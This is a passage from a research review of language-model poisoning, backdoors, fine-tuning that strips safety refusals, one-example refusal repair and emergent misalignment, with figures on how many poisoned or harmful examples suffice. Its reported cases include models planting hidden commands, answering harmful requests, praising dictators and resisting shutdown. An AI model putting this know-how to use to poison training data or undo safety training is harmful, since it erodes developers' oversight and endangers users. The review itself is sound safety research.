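The number of poisoned examples a model needs depends on the learning rate, among other things. With 1,000 training examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed about 20 poisoned examples to pass 80% at the highest learning rate Souly and colleagues tried, and about 90 at the lowest, which was one-sixteenth of the highest. This is a 4.5-fold increase, whereas the toy model without a pull predicts a 16-fold increase. Llama also needed more poisoned examples at lower learning rates.

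Order also matters. In some experiments, the researchers placed all the harmful requests, both poisoned examples and refusals, at either the beginning or the end of fine-tuning and filled the rest with ordinary questions. Their descriptions of the results appear to conflict. According to the appendix text, 20 poisoned examples are sufficient at the beginning but not at the end. According to the caption of a figure of these experiments, poisoned data at the beginning is "mostly ineffective" and evenly mixed data is the most effective.

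The two descriptions are compatible if 20 examples at the beginning leave a backdoor that later clean training weakens but does not remove. That backdoor would be weaker than one from the same examples mixed evenly, but stronger than one from 20 examples at the end. The appendix supports this reading with its conclusion that the clean training "does not completely remove" a backdoor learned from 20 examples. If this reading is right, "sufficient" is too strong a word. In both descriptions, 100 or more poisoned examples at the end are highly effective.

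The failure of 20 poisoned examples at the end of training is surprising, since no clean data follows them. Souly and colleagues infer that the ordinary questions before them made the backdoor harder to learn. With 1,000 training examples instead of 10,000, and so less clean data beforehand, fewer poisoned examples were enough at the end. They have no good explanation, but guess that the clean training moved the weights to a point where the model learns the behavior less easily. In Pythia, by contrast, the amount of earlier pretraining made no difference. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of questions may change a model in ways that pretraining on varied text does not.

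The effect of order also depends on the learning rate, which developers often lower steadily over a run. When the researchers did so, poisoned examples mixed evenly through the training data worked about as well as before, but those placed at the end stopped working because the weights barely changed by then.

### How backdoors fade

The backdoor weakens if clean training continues after the last poisoned example. Souly and colleagues trained three Pythia models on different mixtures of poisoned and clean data until the German backdoor worked almost every time, then continued with clean pretraining for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate fell slowly in all three. One model's rate fell faster than another's at first but was the higher of the two after 3,000 steps, so the speed of early forgetting was a poor predictor of how much of the backdoor would remain. Because they tested only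 three mixtures, the researchers drew no conclusions about which ones make a backdoor last longest.

In another experiment, the researchers trained the checkpoint from step 142,000 on five fully poisoned batches, then on clean data for the rest of the original schedule. Each tenfold increase in clean training steps lowered the attack's success rate by about the same amount. Chang and colleagues found a similar pattern in how models forget facts.

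The backdoor faded more in fine-tuned Llama models. When the poisoned examples came first and 100,000 clean examples followed, the backdoor's success rate fell to nearly zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. Timing is part of the reason that 100,000 clean examples can erase a backdoor when they come afterward but make little difference when mixed with the poisoned examples. In a shuffled data set of 100,000 with 50 poisoned examples, a poisoned example appears about every 60 gradient steps, and the last appears shortly before training ends.

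Timing doesn't seem to explain everything, however. Suppose the pull in the toy model shrinks an early shift to 5% of its size by the end of a run. The same pull would leave an evenly mixed run with about a third of the shift it would otherwise have accumulated, so that run should need about three times as many poisoned examples. The fitted formula implies that it needs only three or four more examples. One possible explanation is that the success rate can be near zero while some of the shift remains, as long as the shift is below the level at which the behavior appears. Another is that spaced exposures produce a more durable change than bunched ones. That would be consistent with the inefficiency of dense batches, though Souly and colleagues didn't test it directly.

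Training that directly opposes the behavior works much faster. The researchers took GPT-3.5 Turbo models that they had trained to switch to German and fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 of these examples weakened the backdoor considerably but didn't eliminate it, and 100 brought the attack success rate below 30%. Similar training brought Pythia's success rate close to zero. These experiments were stand-ins for safety training, and it is still unknown whether backdoors survive the full version. Still, a few directly relevant examples removed much of a behavior that a few examples had created, while in Llama this took 100,000 unrelated examples.

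### Different behaviors, different numbers

Souly and colleagues tested fairly simple behaviors and left open whether more complex ones require more data. Later studies suggest that the number of poisoned examples required varies widely.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026), a single-author preprint, describes a backdoor in a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to classify prompts as malicious or harmless. The poisoned examples trained the model to label malicious prompts as harmless when they contained a trigger. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Ten poisoned examples had practically no effect, while with 25 the attack worked on every test prompt. In a finer test with three seeds per count, the average success rate rose from 31% with 15 examples to 73% with 20 and 94% with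 24. These counts are of distinct examples. Training made about five and a half passes over the data, so with 25 examples the model saw poisoned examples roughly 140 times.

Lelle's results also show that the number of poisoned examples needed depends on more than the behavior. A 7-billion-parameter model reached a 58% success rate with five poisoned examples, while the smaller model was still at 0%. Halving the rank of the LoRA weights, which limits how much those weights can express, cut the smaller model's success rate with 25 examples from 100% to about 53%. With a different trigger, built from common words, the rate was 79%.

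In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found that a more complex behavior needed far more examples. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to work as an agent that issues commands on a computer. The backdoor made it add a hidden command to its normal work whenever the date in its instructions fell in a particular year. Across 161 runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if the attack succeeded at least 90% of the time. The backdoor was never installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data. Installation became common with about 1,000 or more.

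Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters and their share does not. They grouped the runs by share and found no steady trend. The backdoor became established in 22 of 48 runs with a share of 25–35%, but in only 6 of 17 with a share of 35–45%. With so few runs, that dip could easily be chance, and over the whole range the rate rises from none of 18 runs with a share below 15% to all four with a share above 65%. The amount of clean data also varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues. The minimum of 750 is stronger evidence than the grouping, but it may partly reflect short training, because runs with less data also took fewer gradient steps. Clean examples did keep the behavior tied to its trigger.

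Chance had a large effect near the threshold. Four runs with the same 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, differing only in the random seed, had success rates of 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%. Their final training losses were nearly identical. The average result of many runs can therefore be a poor predictor of any single run.

The threshold may have been high because the trigger was hard to distinguish from normal inputs. Every clean example also contained a date, but in a different year, so the model had to learn to behave differently for one particular year. A rare string of characters, by contrast, appears in no clean example.

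The most demanding test is in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026). They pretrained models of 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then turned each into a command-line agent through supervised fine-tuning, human-preference training and reinforcement learning. Only the pretraining data contained poisoned documents, which associated a trigger with a specific command. The researchers ran each agent 32 times on every prompt and counted the attack as successful if the command appeared at least once.

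With a rare string as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command on 20.0% of prompts when 0.1% of the corpus (about 500,000 documents) was poisoned. The rate fell to 0.8% when 0.01% (about 50,000 documents) was poisoned, and was 1.4% at 0.0005% (2,500 documents). The slight increase is probably noise, because each figure comes from a single run. Without the trigger, the agents never produced the command on the same tasks. So with 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as the gibberish experiment required, the backdoor still worked, but only rarely.

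These results don't contradict the finding that count matters more than share. The corpus was the same size in every run, so lowering the share also lowered the count, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. It also doesn't show that complexity alone was responsible, because Hu and colleagues tested their models after full post-training, while Souly and colleagues tested the gibberish backdoor directly after pretraining.

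| Planted behavior | Model and training | Poisoned examples and result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, pretraining | 100 failed, 250 worked | Souly and colleagues |
| Switching to German | GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuning | 50 to 90 for 80% success | Souly and colleagues |
| Wrong label for a prompt | 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuning | 10 failed, 25 worked | Lelle |
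| Hidden extra command | 4 billion parameters, fine-tuning | Fewer than 750 failed, about 1,000 often worked | Pallakonda and colleagues |
| Particular command | 4 billion parameters, pretraining and post-training | 2,500 gave 1.4%, 500,000 gave 20% | Hu and colleagues |

The same number of documents also had very different effects depending on their content. Hu and colleagues tried a second trigger, a kind of file path that occurs naturally in users' requests. At a share of 0.1%, averaged over three seeds, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command on 92.7% of prompts with this trigger and on 10.5% with the rare string. Changing how the documents presented the association reduced the file-path figure to 3.2%.

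The rate also rose with model size. With the file-path trigger, it was 13.1% at 600 million parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion, although every model had trained on the same amount of clean data. This supports the suspicion that, in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, greater model size partly offset the dilution of the poisoned documents in larger corpora.

### Why a weak trigger can be enough

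*Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers a partial theoretical explanation that distinguishes two kinds of learner. A lazy learner keeps its internal features, the quantities it computes from an input, almost fixed during training and adjusts only how it combines them. A feature learner also changes the features themselves, as modern networks do to a considerable extent.

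In their model, inputs from two classes form two bell-shaped clouds of points. An attacker takes a fraction *π* of one class, shifts those points a distance *α* in a fixed direction, and gives them the label of the other class. The direction is the trigger, and *α* is its strength. The network is a single artificial neuron that computes a score for an input *x*, whose sign determines the predicted class:

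*f*(*x*) = *w*·*x* + (*β*/2)(*u*·*x*)² + *c*

Here *w* contains the ordinary weights on the input, *u* is the direction of a feature, *β* sets how strongly the neuron responds to the square of that feature, and *c* is a constant. Setting *β* to zero gives a linear classifier, which represents a lazy learner. For a feature learner, Seddik and Seddik align *u* as closely as possible with the trigger, a simplified model of what training does.

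The linear classifier can only tilt its weights toward the trigger, by an amount proportional to *πα*. The trigger moves an input a distance *α* in the same direction, so it changes the input's score by an amount proportional to *πα*². As *π* falls, the attack keeps the same success rate only if *πα*² stays constant, so the trigger strength *α* must grow in proportion to *π*^(−1/2).

In a feature learner, training creates a detector for the trigger, with a strength *β* proportional to *πα*². On a triggered input, the feature has a value of about *α*, which the neuron squares, so the score changes in proportion to *πα*² × *α*² = *πα*⁴. The required trigger strength therefore grows only as *π*^(−1/4). If the poisoned fraction falls by a factor of 10,000, the trigger must be 100 times as strong for a lazy learner but only 10 times as strong for a feature learner. In both cases, the effect on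 accuracy for clean inputs is of order *π*², which is negligible when *π* is small.

Seddik and Seddik checked these exponents on synthetic data and three sets of images, and the fitted slopes were close to −1/2 and −1/4. On handwritten digits, with 1% of one class poisoned and a trigger strength of 1, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with the learned feature and 15% without it. The image tests were less realistic than they sound because the training points were drawn from normal distributions with the same averages and spread as the images. The poisoned fractions ranged from 1% to 36%, far above those in the pretraining experiments. In a separate comparison, a full network that learned features also needed a weaker trigger than the same network trained in the lazy regime.

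Seddik and Seddik present this as a mechanism consistent with the finding that the required number of documents does not grow with the corpus. But their theory concerns the poisoned fraction and does not derive a constant count. It describes a model that has fully fitted an unlimited supply of data, which contains no particular number of poisoned examples. They leave training on finite data to future work. In the toy model's terms, they calculate the level at which push and pull balance, and that level depends on the poisoned share of the data.

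If a corpus grows twentyfold while the number of poisoned documents stays fixed, the theory predicts that a feature learner needs a trigger about 2.1 times as strong, compared with 4.5 times for a lazy learner. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger at every size and saw no weakening. The theory can therefore explain why dilution weakens a backdoor less than a linear calculation suggests, but not why it has almost no effect.

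The formula *πα*⁴ describes a trade-off between frequency and distinctiveness for rare signals in general. At a fixed trigger strength, halving the share halves the effect on the score, as the naive frequency estimate predicts. But doubling the strength multiplies the effect by 16, enough to offset a signal being 16 times rarer. It is unclear how to define this strength for a reward conflict, or even for a string of characters in a language model's input, since the theory covers only one neuron and points in space.

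## Safety training undone or restored by a handful of examples

The poisoning experiments mixed a few unusual examples into much larger data sets. Other experiments have changed models with even fewer examples, sometimes ten or only one. But in most of these, the examples were the entire data set and the models trained on them repeatedly, so the number of distinct examples is a poor guide to the strength of the signal.

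### Ten harmful examples

Developers use thousands or millions of examples to train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that very little training can undo this. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2 on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, making five passes over the data. Then they gave the models 330 other harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of answers rated 5.

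| Model | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama 2 | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

Five passes over ten examples make 50 exposures. With ten examples per batch, Llama 2 took only five gradient steps. But the learning rate was two and a half times that of the official fine-tuning recipe, and every training example was harmful.

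The number of training passes can matter even when the examples stay the same. In another experiment, Qi and colleagues trained models on ten examples that contained nothing harmful but taught the models to adopt a persona that always obeys the user. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 7.3% of requests addressed to that persona after three passes, 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten. Llama 2's rate was already 54.2% after three passes and changed less after that.

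Adding refusals of harmful requests to the training data weakened the effect considerably. After training on 100 harmful examples alone, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 91.8%. With 10 refusals added it was 72.1%, with 50 it was 26.4%, and with 100 it was 23.0%. Adding 100 refusals halved the share of harmful examples but cut the rate by three quarters, so the refusals did more than dilute the harmful examples. They also trained the model in the opposite direction.

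Unrelated data gives much less protection. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on school mathematics problems mixed with 100 harmful examples. The model then answered 93.6% of harmful test requests, compared with 7.6% after training on mathematics alone. The mathematics set has about 7,500 training problems, so if the researchers used all of them, the harmful examples made up about 1.3% of the data. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that unrelated clean data hardly dilutes a fine-tuning signal.

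Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken refusals. One pass over a general set of harmless instructions raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 5.5% to 31.8%. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may have forgotten some of its safety training, or that training for helpfulness works against caution.

More recent models are vulnerable too. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025, on 100 harmful examples, the percentage of harmful requests it answered rose from 0% to 96.4%.

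### One example that restores refusals

*Safety at One Shot* mainly studies the reverse process, restoring lost refusals. Zhang and colleagues took models that had lost their refusals and fine-tuned them on a single safety example, a question about getting around a system's security checks, paired with a short refusal. Each model saw the example ten times. The table shows the percentage of harmful test requests that each model answered.

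| Model | Original | After 100 harmful examples | After repair | After 1,000 harmful examples | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% | 99.4% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% | 100.0% | 17.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% | 100.0% | 10.6% |

Ten exposures to a refusal thus reversed the effect of at least 1,000 exposures to harmful examples. For GPT-4.1, the researchers used ten examples, the minimum OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts, and the rate of harmful answers fell from 96.4% back to 0%. The repair also worked on backdoors. A Llama 3.1 model that had learned to answer harmful requests containing a trigger did so 92.7% of the time before the repair and never afterward, even though the safety example didn't contain the trigger.

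The researchers chose the example from 256 candidates, which were harmful requests in 11 categories with refusals written by Llama 2. They looked for the example that would make this sum smallest after training:

*D*(original model, repaired model) on harmful requests + *D*(fine-tuned model, repaired model) on ordinary tasks

Here *D* measures how much two models' predictions differ. The first term favors an example that restores the original refusals, and the second favors one that preserves what the model learned in fine-tuning. Choosing the example requires the original model and two further data sets, so the method uses much more information than one example contains. But careful selection doesn't seem essential. On a Llama 2 model that answered 95.2% of harmful requests, training on a single refusal about one kind of harm, such as fraud or malware, lowered the rate to between 0.6% and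 16.4%, depending on the example.

Scores on mathematics, database queries and summaries fell by at most 0.3 points after the repair, but these tests don't measure whether a model had begun to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. All three models in the table answered fewer harmful requests after the repair than they originally did, so it seems to have strengthened a general tendency to refuse instead of returning the models exactly to their earlier state.

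Zhang and colleagues explain the result by the structure of the gradient that a refusal produces. For one layer of weights, the gradient is a large table of numbers that can be split into simple components ranked by size. In the four open models they examined, the 20 largest components accounted for 86% to 95% of the gradient's total squared size. When they added only those components to the weights, the models refused about as often as before the harmful fine-tuning. Each token contributes only one component, so any short example yields few of them, and the concentration isn't surprising in itself.

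In their second, more informative measurement, the gradient of a single general refusal overlapped heavily with the average gradient of all the candidates (0.75 to 0.94, where 1 is complete overlap). Different refusals therefore push the weights in much the same direction, and repeating one has a similar effect to training on many. The toy model likewise assumes that every reward conflict has the same gradient *g*. If conflicts in different settings push the weights in unrelated directions, their effects will add up much less.

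### One mathematics problem, two million attempts

In reinforcement learning, a model can train on a single example very many times. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small base model for mathematics, on one problem at a time. The reward was 1 if the final answer matched the answer key and 0 otherwise.

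Each batch contained 128 copies of the problem, and the model attempted each copy eight times. In each round, the training program used these 1,024 attempts for eight gradient steps. Over 2,000 rounds, the model made about two million attempts at the same problem, and training took 16,000 gradient steps.

Training on the best single problem, from geometry, raised accuracy on MATH500, a test of 500 competition problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems that included this one gave the same result. The average over six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7% with the single problem and to 35.9% with the larger set. Wang and colleagues chose which checkpoint to report by its results on these tests, so the figures for both kinds of training are probably somewhat too high.

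Training on most of the problems they tried raised the MATH500 score by roughly 30 points or more. Two problems produced smaller gains, of 18 and 9 points. The model's answers to these almost never matched the answer key, because the first problem's key was wrong and the second problem was too hard. When every attempt fails, every advantage is zero, so the smaller gains probably came from an entropy term in the training objective, which encourages varied output.

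The opposite problem should arise when all attempts succeed. Within 100 rounds, the model was solving its training problem nearly every time, yet its test scores kept improving. With the geometry problem, its average over the six tests rose another 9.9 points between rounds 500 and 2,000. Wang and colleagues attribute this to occasional wrong answers, which still occur because the entropy term keeps the model trying different approaches. As in DeepSeek's run, a lone wrong answer has a far larger weight in the update than any right one. Without the entropy term, the model improved little after about round 150.

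On this account, the reward affected the weights in the later rounds only through a small minority of attempts, which is the closest these experiments come to a rare reward signal. But all the failures were on the same problem, and the entropy term was also changing the model.

### Distinct examples and exposures

Of the cases in the table below, only the mixture with mathematics problems resembles a rare signal in a larger data set. In all the others, the signal's share of the data was 100%. For reinforcement learning, each graded attempt counts as one exposure.

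| Experiment | Distinct examples | Exposures | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, Llama 2 (Qi and colleagues) | 10 | 50 | 100% | Harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 50.0% |
| Harmful answers, Llama 2 (Qi and colleagues) | 100 | 500 | 100% | Harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 80.0% |
| Harmful answers among mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 (Zhang and colleagues) | 100 | At least 100 | About 1.3%, if the full set was used | Harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 93.6% |
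| One refusal, Llama 3.1 (Zhang and colleagues) | 1 | 10 | 100% | Harmful answers fell from 99.4% to 0.0% |
| One mathematics problem, Qwen2.5-Math (Wang and colleagues) | 1 | About 2 million | 100% | Test accuracy rose from 36.0% to 73.6% |

The exposures also differ in strength, because Wang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000001, one-fiftieth of the rate Qi and colleagues used for Llama 2. Two million weak exposures are hard to compare with 50 strong ones, but neither is a small amount of training on the behavior in question. A reward conflict that appears in one task out of 100,000 would have far less weight than any of these examples, except possibly the harmful ones in the mathematics mixture.

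### Abilities the model already had

None of these models could have learned much from the content of its examples. A few exposures to one refusal, or to one math problem, are too little to teach a policy for thousands of kinds of harmful request or a course's worth of mathematics. More likely, the training made the models use abilities they already had.

Wang and colleagues draw this conclusion about mathematics, since one example "provides almost no additional knowledge". Before training, the base model could almost solve one of their problems, which asked for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. It usually got every step right except the last, a cube root, where its answers varied. The answer key was slightly off, at 12.8 instead of 12.7, and correcting it made little difference to the results.

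Much of the gain came from finishing answers properly. The base model gave a final answer in the required form on only 60% of MATH500 problems, and often ended by repeating itself. When the researchers rewarded it on the sail problem for any readable final answer, right or wrong, its accuracy on MATH500 rose to 65.4%, compared with 72.8% when the reward required a correct answer. About four-fifths of the gain therefore required no information about which answers were correct.

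The model also improved without any change to its weights. Adding the sail problem and a solution written by the model itself to the prompt raised accuracy from 36.0% to 59.0%. For a 7-billion-parameter version, accuracy rose from 51.0% to 75.4%, close to the 79.2% it reached through reinforcement learning on the same problem. A 1.5-billion-parameter version that had already been post-trained started at 73.4% and gained only 1.2 points from training on the problem.

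Better formatting explains only part of the effect. Rewarding correct answers gave 7.4 points more than rewarding readable ones, and on some tests accuracy kept rising after the formatting had stopped improving. When the researchers reduced the sail problem to its cube root, the gain was barely larger than from formatting alone. The rest may depend on practicing a longer chain of reasoning. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that a single well-chosen mathematics problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology. The problem teaches no biology, so this too suggests that the training drew on knowledge the model already had.

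Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama 2's chat version began its answers to 96.1% of harmful test requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When the researchers started its answers with a short refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The base model had learned from ordinary text how to continue a refusal, but it rarely started one.

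Safety training seems to have mainly changed how the model begins its answers. Qi and colleagues compared the chat model's predictions with the base model's on harmful answers and found large differences over the first few tokens and much smaller ones later. Fine-tuning on harmful examples also had the strongest effect on the first tokens, where the gradients were largest. With 100 harmful examples, the rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. So few steps were enough because the model only had to stop opening its answers with a refusal.

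Models also continue to recognize harmful requests while complying with them. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally introduce a model's reply into the middle of its answer and examined the model's internal activity there. From that activity, a simple classifier could distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones, more clearly as the answers got longer.

A model with a beyond-episode goal can presumably also work for reward within the episode, since it does so on most tasks. Reward conflicts might then only need to make this existing behavior more common, and the fine-tuning results suggest that can take few examples. Learning a new behavior, such as the hidden extra command in Pallakonda and colleagues' experiments, took hundreds of examples or more.

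### How deep the changes go

Changes of this kind may be shallow. In 2023, Qi and colleagues concluded from their results that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes" to a model. Repairs may be shallow too. If ten exposures can restore refusals, a few harmful examples might remove them again. Zhang and colleagues leave for future work defenses against adversaries who adapt to the repair.

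The 2024 paper offers a reason why safety training affects only the first tokens of an answer. In reinforcement learning, the model receives rewards for answers it generates itself. Once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it hardly ever generates the rest of a harmful answer, so training has almost nothing to penalize there. Training on tasks where reward conflicts with a long-term goal could likewise stop penalizing that goal once the model has learned to set it aside in those tasks.

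Shallow changes can still spread widely. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 model on harmless requests that it tended to refuse, paired with ordinary helpful answers. The training data contained no harmful content. When the requests shared an obvious surface feature, the model refused 94% of them before training, and afterward it complied with only 5% of harmful requests. When the requests had no such feature, the model refused 91% of them before training, and afterward it complied with 69% of harmful requests.

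The researchers think that the model learned to ignore the surface feature in the first version, while in the second it became less likely to refuse in general. Each figure comes from a single run, but the difference is large. In some versions of a smaller model, compliance with harmful requests rose early, then largely fell back as training continued on the same data, without any training against it.

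Safety training need not be shallow, because the depth of a change depends on the training method. Qi, Panda and their colleagues trained models on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. These models differed from the base model further into their answers and better resisted several known ways of getting around refusals. A fine-tuning method that restricts how much the first few tokens of an answer can change also made refusals last longer under harmful fine-tuning.

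In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training in stages lowered the probability of unsafe text throughout an answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the reduction was 2.7 times as large as with a standard method. The researchers say this made it harder to steer the models into harmful answers by supplying the opening words.

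## Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

In most of the experiments on refusals, a model's new behavior resembled its new training data. Some narrow data sets also change how a model behaves on subjects the examples don't cover.

### Insecure code

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained security flaws and didn't point them out. Afterward the model also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that it praised dictators and recommended crimes. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) mentions calls for the eradication of humanity and advice to use violence to get money quickly. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behavior that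 follows fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example.

A control experiment used the same insecure code but framed it as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The two data sets were otherwise nearly identical, so the flawed code alone cannot explain the effect. The course framing implied that the writer was helping a teacher rather than slipping flawed code to an unsuspecting user.

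The size of the effect depends on the test questions. According to Nadaf, the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on 8 selected questions but 6% of the time on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had chosen in advance. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that Betley's team picked the 8 afterward because they showed interesting behavior. The 6% is therefore the better estimate of how broadly the model changed.

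### Bird names and other harmless data

A small set of harmless examples can also have broad effects. In another 2025 study, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 archaic bird names, and the model took on the persona of someone from the 19th century. The individual names have little to do with telegraphs or politics, but most text that uses them is old, so producing old-fashioned text in general is one way to get the names right.

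*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for small data sets that change a model's behavior in unexpected ways. Programs wrote, rewrote or selected sets of about 150 prompts and responses, fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each set, and kept the sets that increased one of eight target behaviors, such as resisting shutdown. The programs also favored data that looked ordinary and whose effect other models failed to predict. The search produced 6,575 data sets, many of which also increased the target behavior in other models. Machine learning researchers who tried to identify which behavior a data set would cause were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

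This collection shows that 150 ordinary-looking examples can be enough to change unrelated behavior, but not that they usually are, because the search discarded the failures. The bar for success was also fairly low, since a data set counted if the trained model showed the behavior clearly more often than the untrained model and in at least three test responses. Ye and colleagues cite one case from practice, in which a data set of business skills used to train Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 turned out to make the model more dishonest.

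### How much bad data it takes

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI mixed correct and incorrect answers in varying proportions, keeping each data set at 6,000 examples. With subtly wrong health advice, GPT-4o became mildly misaligned when 25% of the examples (1,500) were bad. With insecure code, it took 75% (4,500).

*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports a lower threshold for the same model. With 10% incorrect data, GPT-4o's answers were already much less accurate and less safe than before fine-tuning. However, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless instructions can weaken safety by itself, so the incorrect examples may not have caused all of the decline.

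Neither study can separate the effect of the number of bad examples from the effect of their share of the data, because in a data set of fixed size each additional bad example replaces a good one. The good examples in these mixtures were correct answers to the same kinds of request, so they trained the model in the opposite direction, much as added refusals did in the experiments with harmful examples. The clean documents in the backdoor experiments did not have this opposing effect. That may be one reason 250 poisoned documents were enough in those experiments, while 1,500 bad answers out of 6,000 had only a mild effect in these.

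Schreiber and Goldstein instead measured how many examples were needed by testing models during training. They trained 12 open models on 5,400 insecure coding examples, in 43 gradient steps of up to 128 examples each, and compared each model at regular checkpoints with a copy trained on secure code. Each run made one pass over the data, so no example was repeated. In the seven runs that produced emergent misalignment, the misalignment became detectable only after the model had learned most of the coding task, 93% on average. For DeepSeek-V3.1, a model with 671 billion parameters, the last checkpoint without detectable misalignment was step 8, after about 1,000 examples.

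| Model and data | What varied | Dose at which misalignment appeared | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, health advice | Share of bad examples among 6,000 | 25% (1,500 examples) | Wang and colleagues |
| GPT-4o, code | Share of bad examples among 6,000 | 75% (4,500 examples) | Wang and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, code | Training steps, all examples bad | After step 8 (about 1,000 examples) | Schreiber and Goldstein |
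| Qwen3-235B, code | Training steps, all examples bad | After step 12 or 24 (about 1,500 or 3,100 examples) | Schreiber and Goldstein |
| Llama 3.1 70B, code | Training steps, all examples bad | After step 28 (about 3,600 examples), in one run of two | Schreiber and Goldstein |

The researchers conclude that emergent misalignment is an artifact of overtraining, which developers can avoid by stopping training early. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found it harder to separate misalignment from learning the task. In most of their runs, misalignment rose steadily as the loss on the narrow training data fell. They tried several learning-rate schedules, but none produced a model that learned the narrow data equally well and behaved substantially better elsewhere.

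### Why a narrow lesson can spread

One explanation is that internet text comes from a huge number of authors, so a model learns during pretraining to represent what kind of author is writing because this improves its predictions. Authors' traits carry over between subjects. Someone who gives reckless medical advice is more likely than others to give reckless financial advice, so a single internal quantity for recklessness helps with predictions on many subjects. Post-training then makes a helpful, careful assistant the model's usual character.

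Fine-tuning this model on bad answers makes them more probable through two kinds of change. The model can learn a habit specific to the subject, such as leaving user input unchecked in code, or its usual character can shift toward one that would write such answers. Training doesn't favor either change, so it produces some of both. But the shift in character also affects answers about money, politics and health. In the security-course version, a helpful character would already write the insecure code, so much less shift is needed.

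A simplified calculation, which does not come from any of these studies, shows what determines the spread. Let *u* be a quantity inside the model that affects only code, and *v* one that affects answers on every subject. Each unit of *u* raises the log-odds of insecure code by *a*, and each unit of *v* raises them by *b*. The gradient moves each quantity in proportion to its effect on the training examples. If training has moved *u* by *c·a*, it has therefore moved *v* by *c·b*, where *c* grows with the amount of training. The log-odds of insecure code have then risen by *c*(*a*² + *b*²). If *v* affects harmful answers on other subjects equally strongly, their log-odds have risen by *c·b*², so the fraction of the change that spreads is

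*b*² / (*a*² + *b*²)

If both quantities have the same effect on the training examples, half of the change spreads. If the shared quantity has three times the effect of the specific one, 90% spreads, and if it has a third of the effect, 10% does. If the model has no shared quantity, *b* is zero and none of the change spreads.

The same calculation can explain why misalignment appears late. Suppose that *a* and *b* are equal, and that before fine-tuning the model writes insecure code 10% of the time and gives a harmful answer to some unrelated question 0.01% of the time. Once the log-odds of insecure code have risen by 6, the model writes it 98% of the time, and the task looks finished. The log-odds of a harmful answer have risen by 3, but the model still gives one only 0.2% of the time, which a test with a few hundred samples could easily miss. Once the log-odds of insecure code have risen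 by 10, the model writes it only slightly more often, but it gives harmful answers 1.5% of the time. The side effect grows from the first step but becomes noticeable only later. In real training, though, the gradient shrinks as the model masters the task, so the last part of the rise may take many steps or never happen.

### Looking for the shared direction

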